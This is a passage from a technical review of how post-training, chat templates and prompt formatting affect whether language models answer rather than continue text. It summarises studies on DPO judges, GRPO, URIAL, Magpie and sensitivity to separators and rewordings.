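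In creative writing, the final Think and Instruct models beat the base model in about 97% of comparisons, but the variety of their stories fell by more than 60%. A reader is likely to prefer a single story from a tuned model, but may find sixteen of them repetitive.

### People or models as judges

The gains from DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 came mostly without people comparing replies, so they can't be credited directly to human feedback. Human preferences may still have influenced them indirectly. GPT-4o was the judge for Tülu 3, and its ratings probably reflect some human preferences because OpenAI has long trained its models on human comparisons.

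Lambert and colleagues tested how much the choice of model judge matters. They had five judges label replies to the same 10,000 prompts, then trained a separate model with DPO on each set of labels.

| Judge | Average over all tests | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
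| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B did almost as well as the best proprietary judge. So by 2024, developers of open models could use an open model to produce useful preference data instead of paying contractors or relying on a proprietary service.

This test had no human judges. An experiment to measure what human labels add would keep the prompts, replies and training method fixed, with people labelling one copy of the data and a model labelling the other. People would also need to rate the results, since a model judge could favour the model trained on model-labelled preferences. Ouyang and colleagues used people both to label the training data and to judge the results, which makes their 73% win rate over the demonstration-tuned model better evidence about human preferences. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 show that similar training can work with other judges, but not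 that those judges teach a model what people want as well as human judges do.

### Reinforcement learning without preferences

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) followed DeepSeek's R1-Zero in training base models without demonstrations or preferences. They trained ten models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

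For each problem, the model wrote eight attempts. The training method, called GRPO, compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and the other six go on to a new problem without solving the first. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempts get about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. The model becomes less likely to write such continuations. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore can't be too hard, and the training of Mistral 7B broke down on the harder set.

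The study's closest measure of whether a model answers is the share of its outputs that hit the length limit. The researchers tracked this share because, early in training, base models often failed to stop. For most models it stayed below 5% as their answers grew longer. Mistral 7B was an exception, and its overlong outputs were gibberish in mixed languages. A low share doesn't prove that a model answers, since a continuation can also end before the limit, but the gains in mathematics suggest that most of these models did answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, went from 39.7% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

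Training only on mathematics also made the models slightly better at following other instructions. All ten gained between 3 and 9 points on IFEval, but their scores stayed low. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 16.1% to 25.1%, and the best of the ten, Qwen-2.5-32B, reached 31.2%. In OLMo 3, where the base model started much higher, rewards for mathematics added 3 points, rewards for following instructions added 15, and demonstrations added more than 33. Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to finish a task without teaching it to follow the other requests in a prompt.

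Part of a model's improvement on a benchmark may come from a change in answer format. One version of OLMo 3, trained for longer with rewards for working code, rose from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval but only from 23.9% to 25.4% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. A large gain in programming ability should have raised both scores substantially. More likely, the base model's HumanEval outputs had a formatting fault that made the programs fail, and the training removed it.

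### Style or ability?

These experiments also bear on LIMA's claim that tuning mostly teaches style. On GSM8K, the OLMo 3 base model solved 56% of problems on the first attempt, but 95% at least once in 16 attempts. The final Think model solved 93% on the first attempt. Most of the apparent new ability on this test is therefore greater reliability on problems the base model could already solve.

Harder problems fit the claim less well. In geometry, the base model solved 50% of problems with 16 attempts, compared with 63% for the final Instruct model, though some of the OLMo 3 training data overlaps with this test. Zeng and colleagues found a larger gap for Mistral-Small-24B on competition mathematics. The trained version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base even when each had up to 128 attempts, which the researchers take as evidence of better reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues note a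 different result from Yue and others in 2025, in which base models overtook models trained on checked rewards when both had many attempts.

LIMA's claim therefore seems about right for the change from continuing text to answering questions, but too strong as a description of everything developers now do after pretraining. Large-scale reinforcement learning is a much bigger intervention than training on 1,000 demonstrations, and LIMA's claim wasn't about it.

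### When format rewards backfire

Zeng and colleagues tried to reward the right answer format directly by taking away a point whenever a model failed to put its final answer in a box, a standard way of marking answers in mathematical typesetting. Llama-3.1-8B wrote longer and longer outputs without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but it also did worse later in training. A weak base model will often solve a problem but leave out the box, and the penalty then discourages a correct solution.

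Teaching the model to follow instructions before reinforcement learning didn't help either. The researchers first tuned Mistral-Small-24B on demonstrations from a general dataset for different numbers of steps. Without this tuning, the model averaged 49.6% on six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning. Ten steps of tuning lowered the average to 48.2%, 200 steps to 38.9% and 4,000 steps to 34.0%. The researchers suggest that imitating the demonstrations made the model less able to find new ways of solving problems. These results don't show whether a dataset with longer worked solutions would have the same effect.

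A plainer prompt did help the weaker models. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and the two smallest Qwen models, the researchers used the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" followed by "Let's think step by step." The stronger models got a chat template and an instruction to box the answer. With that prompt, the weaker models produced large amounts of irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training, and the training became unstable.

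## The same model with and without a chat template

The format of a prompt can also determine whether a fully trained model answers a question or continues the text. Researchers can test this by sending the same question to the same model twice, once as plain text and once inside a chat template.

### How a template ends the user's turn

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, write the input to a chat model as three pieces joined end to end:

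$$x = T_{\text{pre}} \oplus q \oplus T_{\text{post}}$$

Here $q$ is the user's message and $T_{\text{pre}}$ is the text that opens the user's turn. $T_{\text{post}}$ closes that turn and opens the model's. In Llama 3 it consists of an end-of-turn token and a header containing the word "assistant".

Given the plain text "Translate to English: Je t'aime", the model first predicts what comes after "aime". In a chat, it first predicts what comes after the assistant header, so it doesn't need to predict whether the French is finished.

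The closing marks work because developers put every training pair into the same template, as *Position* (2025) describes. BLOOMZ had only a space where the closing mark would go. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) compares a special token to a character invented to separate files, because any existing character might already appear in a file.

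A chat model could still begin its own turn with "beaucoup", but its training makes this unlikely. This claim is inferred from the model's design rather than from a measured rate.

Special tokens can also cause problems. The developers of OLMo 3 tried adding instruction data with chat tokens late in pretraining, and the model began writing those tokens in its answers. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. When they wrote the same template in ordinary text, the model scored 46.02. *Olmo 3* attributes the failure to tokens the model had never seen in pretraining. A similar problem might explain why special tokens worked badly as separators for BLOOMZ, though nobody has tested this.

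### Answering rates with three kinds of wrapping

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often base models answer at all, which most studies leave out. They took 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gave them to six base models: three from the Qwen2.5 family, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. They compared three wrappings:

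- **No template:** the model receives only the question.
- **R1 template:** ordinary text introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who reasons before answering. The question follows the label "User:", and the prompt ends with "Assistant:" and a tag that opens the reasoning.
- **Qwen-Math template:** ChatML tokens surround the question, and a system prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box.

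GPT-4o-mini then classified each output as answering the question or continuing the text, regardless of quality. The resulting rate is a fairly direct estimate of $P(F)$, the chance that a model treats the input as finished, and doesn't depend on the model's math ability.

The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the questions without a template.

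These rates depend on one model judge's decisions and cover only mathematics. The questions were also complete, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a full stop is missing.

The R1 template works differently from a chat template in a tuned model. An untuned model hasn't learned that a particular token ends the user's turn, but the R1 template describes a conversation in which the assistant speaks next, so the model can continue the text by answering. The "A:" that people used to put after questions for GPT-3 worked the same way.

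Liu and colleagues then tested two Qwen2.5-Math models on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage solved.

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

(The paper prints one of the five scores behind the 38.2 as 0.2, for the AIME 2024 competition. The average is correct only if that score was 20.0.)

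On MATH-500, one of the five sets, the 7B model solved 69.0% of the problems without a template and none with the R1 template. The parameters were the same, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain the zero. Even the Qwen-Math template lowered the model's score by nearly 12 points on average.

The choice of template also changes how much a training method appears to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model by reinforcement learning with each of the three wrappings. Given a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The version that started with the R1 template gained about 32 points, while the one that started without a template gained only about 7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroyed an ability that training then rebuilt. Zeng and colleagues used a chat template for their stronger Qwen models, so some of the gains they reported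 may also have been recovered ability.

### Why Qwen2.5 didn't need a template

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers. Training on such text maximizes

$$\log p_\theta(q,o)=\log p_\theta(q)+\log p_\theta(o\mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question and $o$ the answer. The second term is what instruction tuning increases. After enough of this text, the most likely thing to follow a question is its answer, even without a marker. A template would then make the prompt look less like the training data, which could explain the lower scores.

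There is some support for this. According to Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining did include question-and-answer pairs from chat-model data, but it is uncertain whether the developers joined the pairs into plain text. To imitate the suspected recipe, Liu and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.2-3B that already had extra training on mathematical web text and trained it further on joined questions and answers. The resulting model improved much more under reinforcement learning than the original Llama did, but so did the version with only the extra web-text training, so this is weak evidence about the joined format. A more direct test would be to check whether the Llama trained on joined pairs answers plain questions more often.

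Memorization may also have raised Qwen's scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a template on only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and the model reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of them. Given 80% of each question, it answered correctly 63.8% of the time, close to the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues measured with whole questions.

The two explanations overlap, because a memorized problem with its solution is also a question followed by an answer. New questions could help distinguish them, since a model that has learned the general pattern should answer those too, even if it gets many wrong. Liu and colleagues took their 500 questions from a published training set, which Qwen2.5 may have seen, so the 100% answering rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

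The memorization test also shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still continues text. Given part of a question, it often completed the question and then solved it. Similarly, BLOOMZ reportedly adds French words to a sentence and then translates the longer sentence. But completing the question first is a sensible response to half a mathematics problem.

### Instruction data in recent base models

Some developers now openly include instruction data in pretraining. About 5 billion of the last 100 billion or so tokens before OLMo 3's long-context training came from FLAN, and 1.1 billion came from the demonstrations used for Tülu 3. Together, these are nearly three times the 2.09 billion tokens used to fine-tune the largest BLOOMZ. Another 14% or so of the mix was synthetic questions and answers. In a trial on an earlier version of the mix, instruction data and worked reasoning raised the average base-model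 score from 48.8 to 50.7.

OLMo 3's base model is instruction-tuned by the same standard that BLOOMZ is. This probably explains why a model judge rated its replies about as highly as those of the Instruct model after demonstration tuning.

The American company Arcee AI distinguishes between two kinds of base model. In *Trinity Large*, it announced "Base", taken after 17 trillion tokens of pretraining, and "TrueBase", taken after 10 trillion and "without any instruct data". The model card, *Trinity-Large-Base*, describes Base as captured before any instruction tuning, but lists only TrueBase as having no instruction data. VentureBeat explains that developers typically add such data in the later phases of pretraining, which TrueBase didn't go through.

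Even TrueBase may have been trained on question-and-answer text. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text, some of it made by turning web pages into question-and-answer pairs. They used the same mixture in every phase, but with more mathematics and code later. The first phase covered about 11 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens, so TrueBase comes from that phase and was probably trained on some of the pairs, though their share is unclear.

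In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) trained models from scratch on instructions with answers alone, so the models had no earlier stage in which they only learned to continue ordinary text. To make the data, they turned real users' requests into about 18 million instruction templates and filled these in with material from pretraining documents, which gave them billions of instructions with answers. With the same number of training tokens, these models beat conventionally pretrained ones on tests of free-form responses.

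At least one other recent base model still treats an instruction as text to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows this in a single demonstration with a three-billion-parameter Ministral base model from December 2025.

The label "base" therefore no longer guarantees that a model is untuned in the sense used here. It often means only that the developer hasn't begun official post-training. Someone who needs an untuned model should check the pretraining data, if it is public, then send the model plain questions and count how many it answers, as Liu and colleagues did.

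None of this instruction data requires a preference-training stage, though human preferences may have influenced it through the chat models that wrote much of it. For example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions for OLMo 3.

### Prompting an untuned model with examples

An untuned model can also learn from the prompt what kind of text should come next. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that when a model fails without such help, it usually fails by repeating the question, inventing more questions, adding background, or answering unhelpfully. Their method, URIAL, puts a set of rules and three example exchanges before the user's question. The example answers are polite and well organized, like a chat assistant's. On 1,000 instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had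 supervised tuning, and Llama-2-70B-chat, which also had RLHF.

Lin and colleagues explain this by comparing the next-token predictions of tuned and untuned models. The tuned model first answers a question $q$, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, then look up the rank of the tuned model's next token $o_t$ in

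$$p_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first in the chat model also ranked first in the base model, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Across three pairs of models, the paper reports that 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three, although the Llama figures imply 7.8%. Most of these "shifted" tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, mostly ranked first in both models.

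Only one of the three tuned models was trained with RLHF. The other two had only supervised training, yet their share of shifted tokens was similarly low, and many of the same words were among the shifted tokens. By this measure, RLHF didn't change the base model in a distinctive way.

Even when agreement is high, the base model might not have answered by itself, because at each point it sees the tuned model's answer so far and only has to continue it. If the two models disagree on only the first token of a 50-token reply, the agreement is 98%, but that token might be the choice between "I" and "beaucoup". Lin and colleagues found that the differences were largest near the start of a reply, which fits the idea that a small push at the beginning is often enough to get the base model to answer.

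Later work found the prompt less effective than it first seemed. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared the prompt with official tuned models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores replies in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Model family | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
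| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The first two pairs are close, and Lin and colleagues included both base models in their original study. The gap is much larger for the newer Llama models and for GPT-4. OpenAI gave the researchers access to GPT-4's base model, so the last row also shows that three examples can get useful answers from a proprietary base model.

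Much of the gap between the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 came from the second turn, where they scored 5.04 and 9.03. On the first turn, they scored 7.96 and 8.96. The URIAL prompt contains only single exchanges, and adding second turns to its examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more single-turn examples also helped, but made little difference beyond 10 to 30.

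Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's performance came from Lin and colleagues' generation settings. The software always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition, as the third rule in Hewitt and colleagues' adapter does. With these settings, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

An invented example shows why the settings can matter so much. Suppose that after the French prompt a base model gives "I" a probability of 30% and ten French words 7% each. Always choosing the most probable token would start an answer with "I" every time, but random sampling would start with a French word 70% of the time. The tuned Mistral, by contrast, did about equally well at every setting.

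The examples worked almost as well without their questions. Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.94 with only the three answers in the prompt and 6.99 with complete pairs. This resembles Hewitt and colleagues' result that tuning on replies alone can teach a model to answer. With only the questions, the model scored 5.90, worse than the 6.52 it got with no examples. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04, which was also worse than giving the answers alone.

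### When the user's turn stays open

Xu and colleagues did the reverse and made a tuned model write the user's side of a conversation. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only $T_{\text{pre}}$, the template text that comes before the user's message. The model wrote a plausible request and then a token that ended it. When they put the request into a complete template, the same model answered it. They repeated this to collect 4 million instructions with responses.

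Llama-3-Instruct had been through both demonstration tuning and preference training, but it still continued text when the template called for a user's message. The experiment suggests that if the software left the user's turn open after "Translate to English: Je t'aime", the model might well add more French, though nobody has counted how often this happens. So in an ordinary chat, the software helps prevent the extra French by closing the turn.

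Magpie also worked with models whose developers had masked the loss on instructions, so tuning never directly trained them to predict a user's message. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models still memorize what instructions look like, but leave the question for later research. Pretraining may also contribute, since its data contains many questions and requests.

The opening marker didn't always work in longer conversations. When Xu and colleagues asked for a second user message, the model occasionally failed to write as the user, especially the smaller 8B version. They added a system prompt to keep it in that role.

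### Tuning and wrapping together

Behavior is hardest to predict when a tuned model receives plain text. In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) found that tuning contributes much less to a model's internal computation on ordinary web text than on chat-style input. This fits Milička and colleagues' use of GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode to continue Czech texts.

Someone who compared ChatGPT with a downloaded copy of BLOOM in late 2022 was comparing systems that differed in both tuning and wrapping. ChatGPT was tuned and its service supplied a template, while BLOOM was untuned and usually received plain text. To measure the effect of tuning, a tester has to keep the wrapping fixed by comparing models within one column of this table. Comparing the same model across a row measures the effect of the wrapping.

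| | Plain text | Inside a template |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned model** | Often continues. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, but the Qwen2.5 base models answered every question. | Answers more often if the template suits it, as Llama and DeepSeek did with the R1 template. A poor match can ruin the answers, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. |
| **Tuned model** | Depends on the text and the training. BLOOMZ may extend a French sentence that lacks a full stop, and GPT-3.5-turbo could continue Czech texts. | Normally answers, because the template closes the user's turn. With the turn left open, Llama-3-Instruct writes the user's message. |

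## Experiments that change punctuation, separators and wording

A chat template marks where the user's turn ends, but the user still chooses the punctuation, layout and wording within that turn. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing the task. If tuning teaches a model what people mean by their requests, tuned models should be less sensitive than base models. If human feedback is what teaches this, most of the drop in sensitivity should come from preference training.

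*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of changing just one character. It cites a 2023 finding by Sclar and others that formatting alone could change a model's score by up to 76 points on one set of tasks.

### One character between examples

Tests of language models often put a few worked examples before each question, with a separator between them. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators, including a newline, a comma and a hash sign, and changed nothing else. They placed the examples and the question together in the user's turn of each model's chat template. The table shows the results on MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on academic subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%.

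| Model | Best score | Worst score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.0 (newline) | 33.7 (ampersand) | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 40.1 (dollar sign) | 25.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 30.8 (question mark) | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (at sign) | 33.0 (question mark) | 45.6 |

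The paper's abstract gives the variation as "±23%", but this is a gap between best and worst, not 23 points in each direction. (It seems to be Qwen's gap, which the paper's summary puts at 23.5 because it overlooks the score for the dollar sign.)

Continuation can't explain the drops for the open-weight models, because these models wrote nothing during the test. Su and colleagues used likelihood scoring, in which software checks which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability. With a bad separator, a wrong letter was more often the most probable answer.

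Unlike the other models, GPT-4o was scored on answers it wrote, because OpenAI's service doesn't provide the necessary probabilities. The gap between its highest and lowest scores therefore isn't comparable with theirs. That gap also comes mostly from two of the 30 separators, the colon and the question mark. GPT-4o scored between 61 and 79 with the other 28, and lower with these two. Still, GPT-4o is proprietary, and using a question mark as the separator more than halved its score.

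When the three smaller models all get the same separator, Su and colleagues' full MMLU scores put Qwen first with 25 of the 30 characters and Gemma first with the other five, which include the newline. Llama-3.1-8B never leads. Su and colleagues also say that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead, but for Llama this is true only if the models get different separators, such as a newline for Llama, a dollar sign for Qwen and a question mark for Gemma.

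Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap was 40 points for the 70B Llama and 29 for the 8B version. The gap varied a lot between tests, though. On ARC, a set of school science questions, no open model's gap exceeded 11 points, and Qwen's was under 2.

### An explanation and a partial remedy

To find out why separators matter, Su and colleagues gave models an artificial task: the prompt lists keys with their values, and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Their estimate of how strongly the model relied on the key it needed was 25% higher with newlines than with spaces. They conclude that a good separator steers the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens, towards the relevant part of the prompt.

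This is plausible for MMLU too, but the experiment covers one model and one task. Familiarity with newlines may also contribute, since they made up 67% of the separators Su and colleagues counted in a set of Tülu demonstrations.

Their remedy was to name the separator in an opening line, which says that the questions below are "separated by" the character in question. The average score over the 30 separators went up for every model they tried this on, but the gap between best and worst didn't always shrink:

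| Test and model | Average, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 → 42.7 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 → 63.9 | 25.0 → 15.7 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7 → 76.5 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 → 57.8 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7 → 83.1 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2 → 77.8 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

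The line is worth adding because it costs nothing, but it's better described as raising scores than as making models robust.

Su and colleagues also tried more training, tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Tülu demonstrations, once with the usual newlines in the chat template and once with random characters in their place. Random characters brought no consistent improvement. Both versions were steady, which the paper doesn't discuss. Their MMLU gaps were only 1.2 points with the usual newlines and 2.2 with random characters, far below those of the larger models. Without scores from before this tuning, we can't tell whether the demonstrations made the model steady or it already was.

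### Trailing spaces and cut words

A small change in the text can also change how the software divides it into tokens. In many models, the token for a word includes the space before it, so "I" with a leading space and "I" without one are different tokens.

When a prompt ends at the last colon in "Translate to English: Je t'aime. Translation:", the natural next token is "I" with its leading space, because training text such as "Translation: I love you" is normally divided that way. If the user accidentally types a space after that colon, the space will often become a separate token, and the right next token is "I" without a space. The model has rarely had to predict that, since the space in training text nearly always belonged to the word after it. To illustrate with invented numbers, the chance of starting with "I" might drop from 60% to 25%, with the remaining probability going to tokens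 that follow a lone space in training text, such as more spaces.

A trailing space could also affect continuation. In "Translate to English: Je t'aime" without a full stop, the likely French continuation "beaucoup" also starts with a token that includes its leading space. A trailing space in the prompt would therefore make both the usual continuation and the usual answer less likely, and we can't tell from the tokens alone which would lose more probability. In a chat template, the closing marker comes after the stray space, so the reply follows a familiar token.

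A prompt that ends partway through a word causes a similar problem. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. If a prompt ends after "Element", Llama-2 can add the "s" as it did in training. Qwen3's training included far fewer examples of this, so it may start a new word instead. This is an inference from how the tokens work. Qin and colleagues didn't test it, and they give the example only to explain why they analysed words instead of tokens.

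### Base models and their tuned versions

Su and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results can't show whether tuning made the models more or less sensitive. Qin and colleagues compared 15 base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families with their tuned versions. They presented each multiple-choice question in five layouts, which differed in capitalization ("Answers" or "ANSWERS"), doubled colons, or the mark after each option letter. All five layouts ended with an answer label, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a missing end-of-input mark.

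A simple measure of sensitivity is how often the model's answer changes. Qin and colleagues instead measured whether the words of the question kept the same influence on the answer. They masked different combinations of words and recorded

$$v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct answer. For two words $a$ and $b$, the joint effect is

$$I_{ab}=v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing)$$

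Here $v(a,b)$ is the score with only those two words visible, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with every word masked. The result is positive if the two words together favour the correct answer more than their separate effects would suggest. Larger combinations $S$ follow the same pattern. If a combination's effect is $I_S$ in one layout and $I'_S$ in another, its sensitivity is

$$\frac{|I_S-I'_S|}{\tfrac12\left(|I_S|+|I'_S|\right)}$$

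The sensitivity is 0 when the effect stays the same and 2 when it changes sign. In the paper's example, the question is which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turns a right answer into a wrong one. The effect of the combination "lay" and "eggs" hardly moved, from 0.6242 to 0.6076, which gives a sensitivity of 0.03. The effect of the combination "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which gives 2. A model's overall score is the average over all combinations with a sizeable effect, all questions and all pairs of layouts.

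These are some of the scores on ARC:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.507 | 1.433 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 1.752 | 1.631 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.578 | 1.368 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.555 | 1.499 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.699 | 1.587 |
| OLMoE-7B | 1.711 | 1.723 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.728 | 1.650 |

The tuned version was less sensitive in 14 of the 15 pairs, all except OLMoE-7B, but the average reduction was only about 5%. Size could matter more than tuning, since the untuned Llama-2-70B was less sensitive than the tuned Llama-2-7B. Putting one worked example in the prompt also made models considerably less sensitive, much as one example helped BLOOM to translate.

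It is less clear how much this matters to users. Most of the sizeable effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, so the measure includes changes that users wouldn't notice from reading the answers. However, Qin and colleagues show that models with lower scores tend to give more consistent answers.

They also tried a more common measure, the similarity of the model's internal representations under two layouts. By that measure, the tuned version was steadier in only 7 of the 15 pairs. They see this as a weakness of the measure, partly because the result conflicts with the general view that tuned models are more robust. That's not a strong argument, since the comparison is supposed to test that view.

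*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports more directly conflicting results, using a sensitivity index that covers spelling errors and rewordings as well as format. Models tuned with the conventional loss were the least sensitive in only one of 15 combinations, and they were often more sensitive than their base models. Llama-3-8B became more sensitive with every training dataset, whereas it had one of the largest improvements in Qin and colleagues' comparison.

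The two studies tested different tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Qin and colleagues used Meta's release, which had preference training, while the other study did its own instruction tuning. Preference training might explain the difference in their results, but Meta also used far more data, and the two studies measured sensitivity in different ways.

Preference training doesn't make a model insensitive to how a prompt is written. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat, an RLHF model, scored 45.48 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best, even though Qin and colleagues ranked it the seventh steadiest of 50 models. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that instruction tuning raises average scores but leaves sensitivity "largely intact", which seems closer to the evidence than either of the stronger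 claims.

### Ten wordings of one instruction

Choi (2026) isolated one kind of training in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, by testing the same models before and after supervised tuning on a single task. The models had to judge whether a passage answers a search query. For each passage, Choi computed

$$s=\log P(\text{Relevant})-\log P(\text{Irrelevant})$$

and ranked 100 candidates by $s$. The measure of success was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

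Before this tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored from 0.20 to 0.48 across ten paraphrases of the instruction. It scored lowest with one of the plainest, "Does the passage answer the query?" followed by the two permitted labels. The larger Qwen3-4B scored above its own average with the same wording, so a prompt that fails with one model isn't necessarily a bad prompt.

Choi then tuned each model with one fixed instruction, which was either short or included a detailed definition of relevance, and tested it on the same ten paraphrases. Neither training instruction was among the paraphrases. The table gives the standard deviation of the ten scores, averaged over three training runs for the tuned models.

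| Model | Before | Tuned with short instruction | Tuned with detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Tuning narrowed the spread in scores by more than half in the two smaller Qwen models. Much of this came from improvement on the lowest-scoring paraphrases. With the short training instruction, the worst paraphrase on Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while the best rose only from 0.48 to 0.54.

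Qwen3-8B was steady to begin with, and neither change in its sensitivity is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the effects of the two training instructions is statistically significant, and the detailed instruction left the model more sensitive than the short one did in all three runs. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same result. Gemma showed the same tendency, though not reliably, and Mistral did not show it.

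Choi started from released instruction-tuned models, so the "before" range from 0.20 to 0.48 comes from a model that already follows instructions.

A second task, on product search, helps to separate sensitivity from continuation. Qwen3-8B had to write "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and it produced a valid label 99.8% of the time. Yet before task tuning its accuracy still varied from 63.8% to 67.0% with the wording. In the terms used earlier for BLOOMZ, $P(F)$ was close to 1, and the wording affected $P(R\mid F)$, the chance of a right answer from a model that is already answering. (Tuning seemed to increase sensitivity on this task when the model wrote its label, but not when the software compared the two labels' probabilities, so part of what testers measure as sensitivity can come from the scoring.)

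### BLOOMZ with an unfamiliar translation prompt

Mao and Yu (2024) found a larger effect in *Tuning LLMs with Contrastive Alignment Instructions for Machine Translation*. They trained the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on sentence pairs between English and 24 languages absent from BLOOM's pretraining, always with the same prompt, and then tested it with five shorter prompts. The table uses Welsh as the example and a slash for each line break, and the scores are averages over all 24 languages.

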